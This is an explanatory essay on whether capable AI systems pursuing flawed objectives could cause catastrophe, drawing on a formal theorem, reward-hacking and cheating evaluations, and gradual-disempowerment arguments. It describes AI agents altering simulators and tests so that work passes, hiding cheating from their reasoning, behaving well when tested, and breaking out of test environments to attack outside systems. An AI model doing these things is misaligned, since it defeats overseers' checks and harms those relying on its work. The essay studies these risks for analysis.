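In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system about what the designer wants to make the system safe. In their model, the designer fixes a measure that scores outcomes. The system knows the outcome of every possible course of action and takes the one whose outcome scores highest.

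Their baseline is the best result to expect from a system that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by such a system would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold between these two levels. The threshold can't be higher than the baseline, so a catastrophe is always worse than not using the system.

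The theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the measure must contain to avoid catastrophe. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.
2. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. Suppose there are a billion possible situations, each with its own achievable outcomes.
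3. The system will choose whichever achievable outcome scores highest, so a safe outcome has to score highest in every situation.
4. If the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, each situation needs its own 10 bits, or 10 billion bits in total.

A person's choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so this would take at least ten billion choices. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For a system that writes software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

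They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its measure combines the number of outages with the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Recorded outages fall while the risk of a huge blackout rises. An incompetent agent would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

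The theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so learning that people dislike one blackout doesn't help the system predict that they would dislike the next. The researchers also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, but the system still can't use what it learns about one group of outcomes to predict the value of another. Real preferences follow patterns that would probably reduce the information needed.

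The estimate in terabytes is also doubtful. It is the amount of information needed to describe an outcome in full, but the theorem requires only enough to pick out a safe one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long the full description is. Nobody knows what share of outcomes would be safe for a real system.

Finally, the designer in the model can't revise the measure after the system starts learning about the world. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continual feedback could make the problem easier, but leave this for future work. They also acknowledge that developers often train a system for a limited time and then use it without changing it. Such a system may not be maximising anything when people use it, so the theorem doesn't show that it would be dangerous.

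Another of their theorems, Goldilocks' Law, concerns limits on capability. They add a KL penalty, like the one developers use for language models, to keep the system close to the harmless baseline behaviour. However little information the designer can provide, some measure and some strength of penalty will together give a better result than the baseline. The only condition is that some behaviours that looked equally good in advance might turn out better than others.

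The researchers say this shows that the right limit yields valuable outcomes, but the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which could be tiny. It also gives operators no method for finding the right measure or penalty.

### Wouldn't a capable system know what people meant?

A competent engineer asked to reduce outages would know not to disable the safety shutdowns. A capable enough AI system should know this too, which is a serious objection to the second premise. A language model is also trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may already have much of the information about people's wishes that the theorem requires.

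However, a system that can identify what people want may still not act on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring of their tasks. When asked, the models could identify this as something users wouldn't want, and they disavowed it. Training had apparently rewarded high scores more consistently than doing what users intended.

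A model's understanding may still make the problem easier to fix, because developers can refer to a principle such as honesty without listing every way to break it. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this when they trained models against covert actions. The second premise therefore depends on whether developers get better at training models to act on what they understand as quickly as the models get better at finding loopholes.

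### Will people hand over the decisions?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. At present, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

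If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to learn skills that a machine will soon have, which makes it harder to go back to relying on people. Kulveit and colleagues add that where an economy already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.

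They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Neither requires a backfire. A company that adopts AI to cut its costs may succeed, and the loss of human influence would be a side effect of thousands of such successes.

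Researchers disagree about how quickly this could happen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expected large economic and social effects to take decades. They expected people and organisations to remain in control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless people find ways to make them faster.

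Slower change would give institutions time to adapt, but it wouldn't remove the competitive pressure. Rules that apply to every competitor could remove it. If all hospitals must have a doctor approve each prescription, no hospital gains an advantage by doing without the doctor. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies made rich by AI will use their money to influence the rules.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted technological progress. An economic crisis or a political backlash could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people might fail to coordinate, but do not prove that they would.

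### Errors that are hard to see or undo

In Christiano's scenario, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually, the most effective ways of doing this are to hide the police's failures and suppress complaints. People grow richer for a while, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no moment when everyone realises that it is. A country that slows down may also fall behind its rivals.

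Most technologies give clearer warnings of danger than AI does. If a new car has faulty brakes, a few accidents will usually reveal the fault, and the manufacturer can recall the car. Some AI systems have already given similar warnings, and others may. But Christiano points out that a society good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one, and so might not prepare for a large one. A model that recognises when it is being tested may also behave well until people rely on it.

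Asking a model whether it has cheated is an unreliable check. The UK AI Security Institute tried this after tests in which models had to find hidden codes by breaking into simulated computer systems. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning either. The institute still caught many attempts by combining an automated monitor with human review, but it warns that these methods may work less well on more capable models.

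Physical limits can contain the damage even if nobody notices the error. If the energy grid has mechanical circuit breakers that software can't adjust, loosening the software's thresholds will do less harm. Security can have the same effect. In one of AISI's tests, a mistake had made the task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The attempt triggered an alarm and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Such limits work only as long as the optimiser can't change them or persuade somebody else to.

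Some losses may be hard to reverse even after everyone has noticed them. For example, strikes work because employers need workers, so they would achieve little in an economy that no longer depended on human labour. Nobody has observed such an economy, so this part of the argument is based on reasoning about incentives.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

In AISI's analysis of recent tests, every AI model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often. The institute thinks the way developers train a model has a large effect on how much it cheats.

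In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to score well without completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports cheating rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, had the lowest rate, at 0.8%.

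These results count against the claim that more capable models inevitably cheat more. They don't isolate the effect of capability, though, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them. A developer with a very capable model may have worked harder to stop it cheating. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the size of a network while keeping its proxy the same, but nobody has published a comparable test of today's largest models.

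### Why a low rate can still mean great harm

The total harm from cheating depends on how many tasks a system does, how often it cheats and how much damage each case causes. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 minor tasks. It cheats on 60% of them, and each case costs $100 to fix, for a total of $60,000. A better agent cheats on only 0.8% of tasks, so the company trusts it with 100,000 tasks, including some that involve large payments. It cheats 800 times. If 799 of those cases cost $100 each and the other costs $5 million, the better agent does about 85 times as much damage.

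The worst failures may also be too rare to appear in a test. If a system causes a disaster once in every 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. A company that uses the system for a million tasks a day would have about ten disasters a day on average.

The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. A less capable agent might have had the same tendency to cheat but been unable to break out. For this reason, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays the same.

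Some developers now report how severe failures are as well as how many occur. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI cautions that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If the figures hold in real use, Astra's serious misbehaviour would cause more harm per task than Sol's only if each incident did, on average, more than about twice as much damage.
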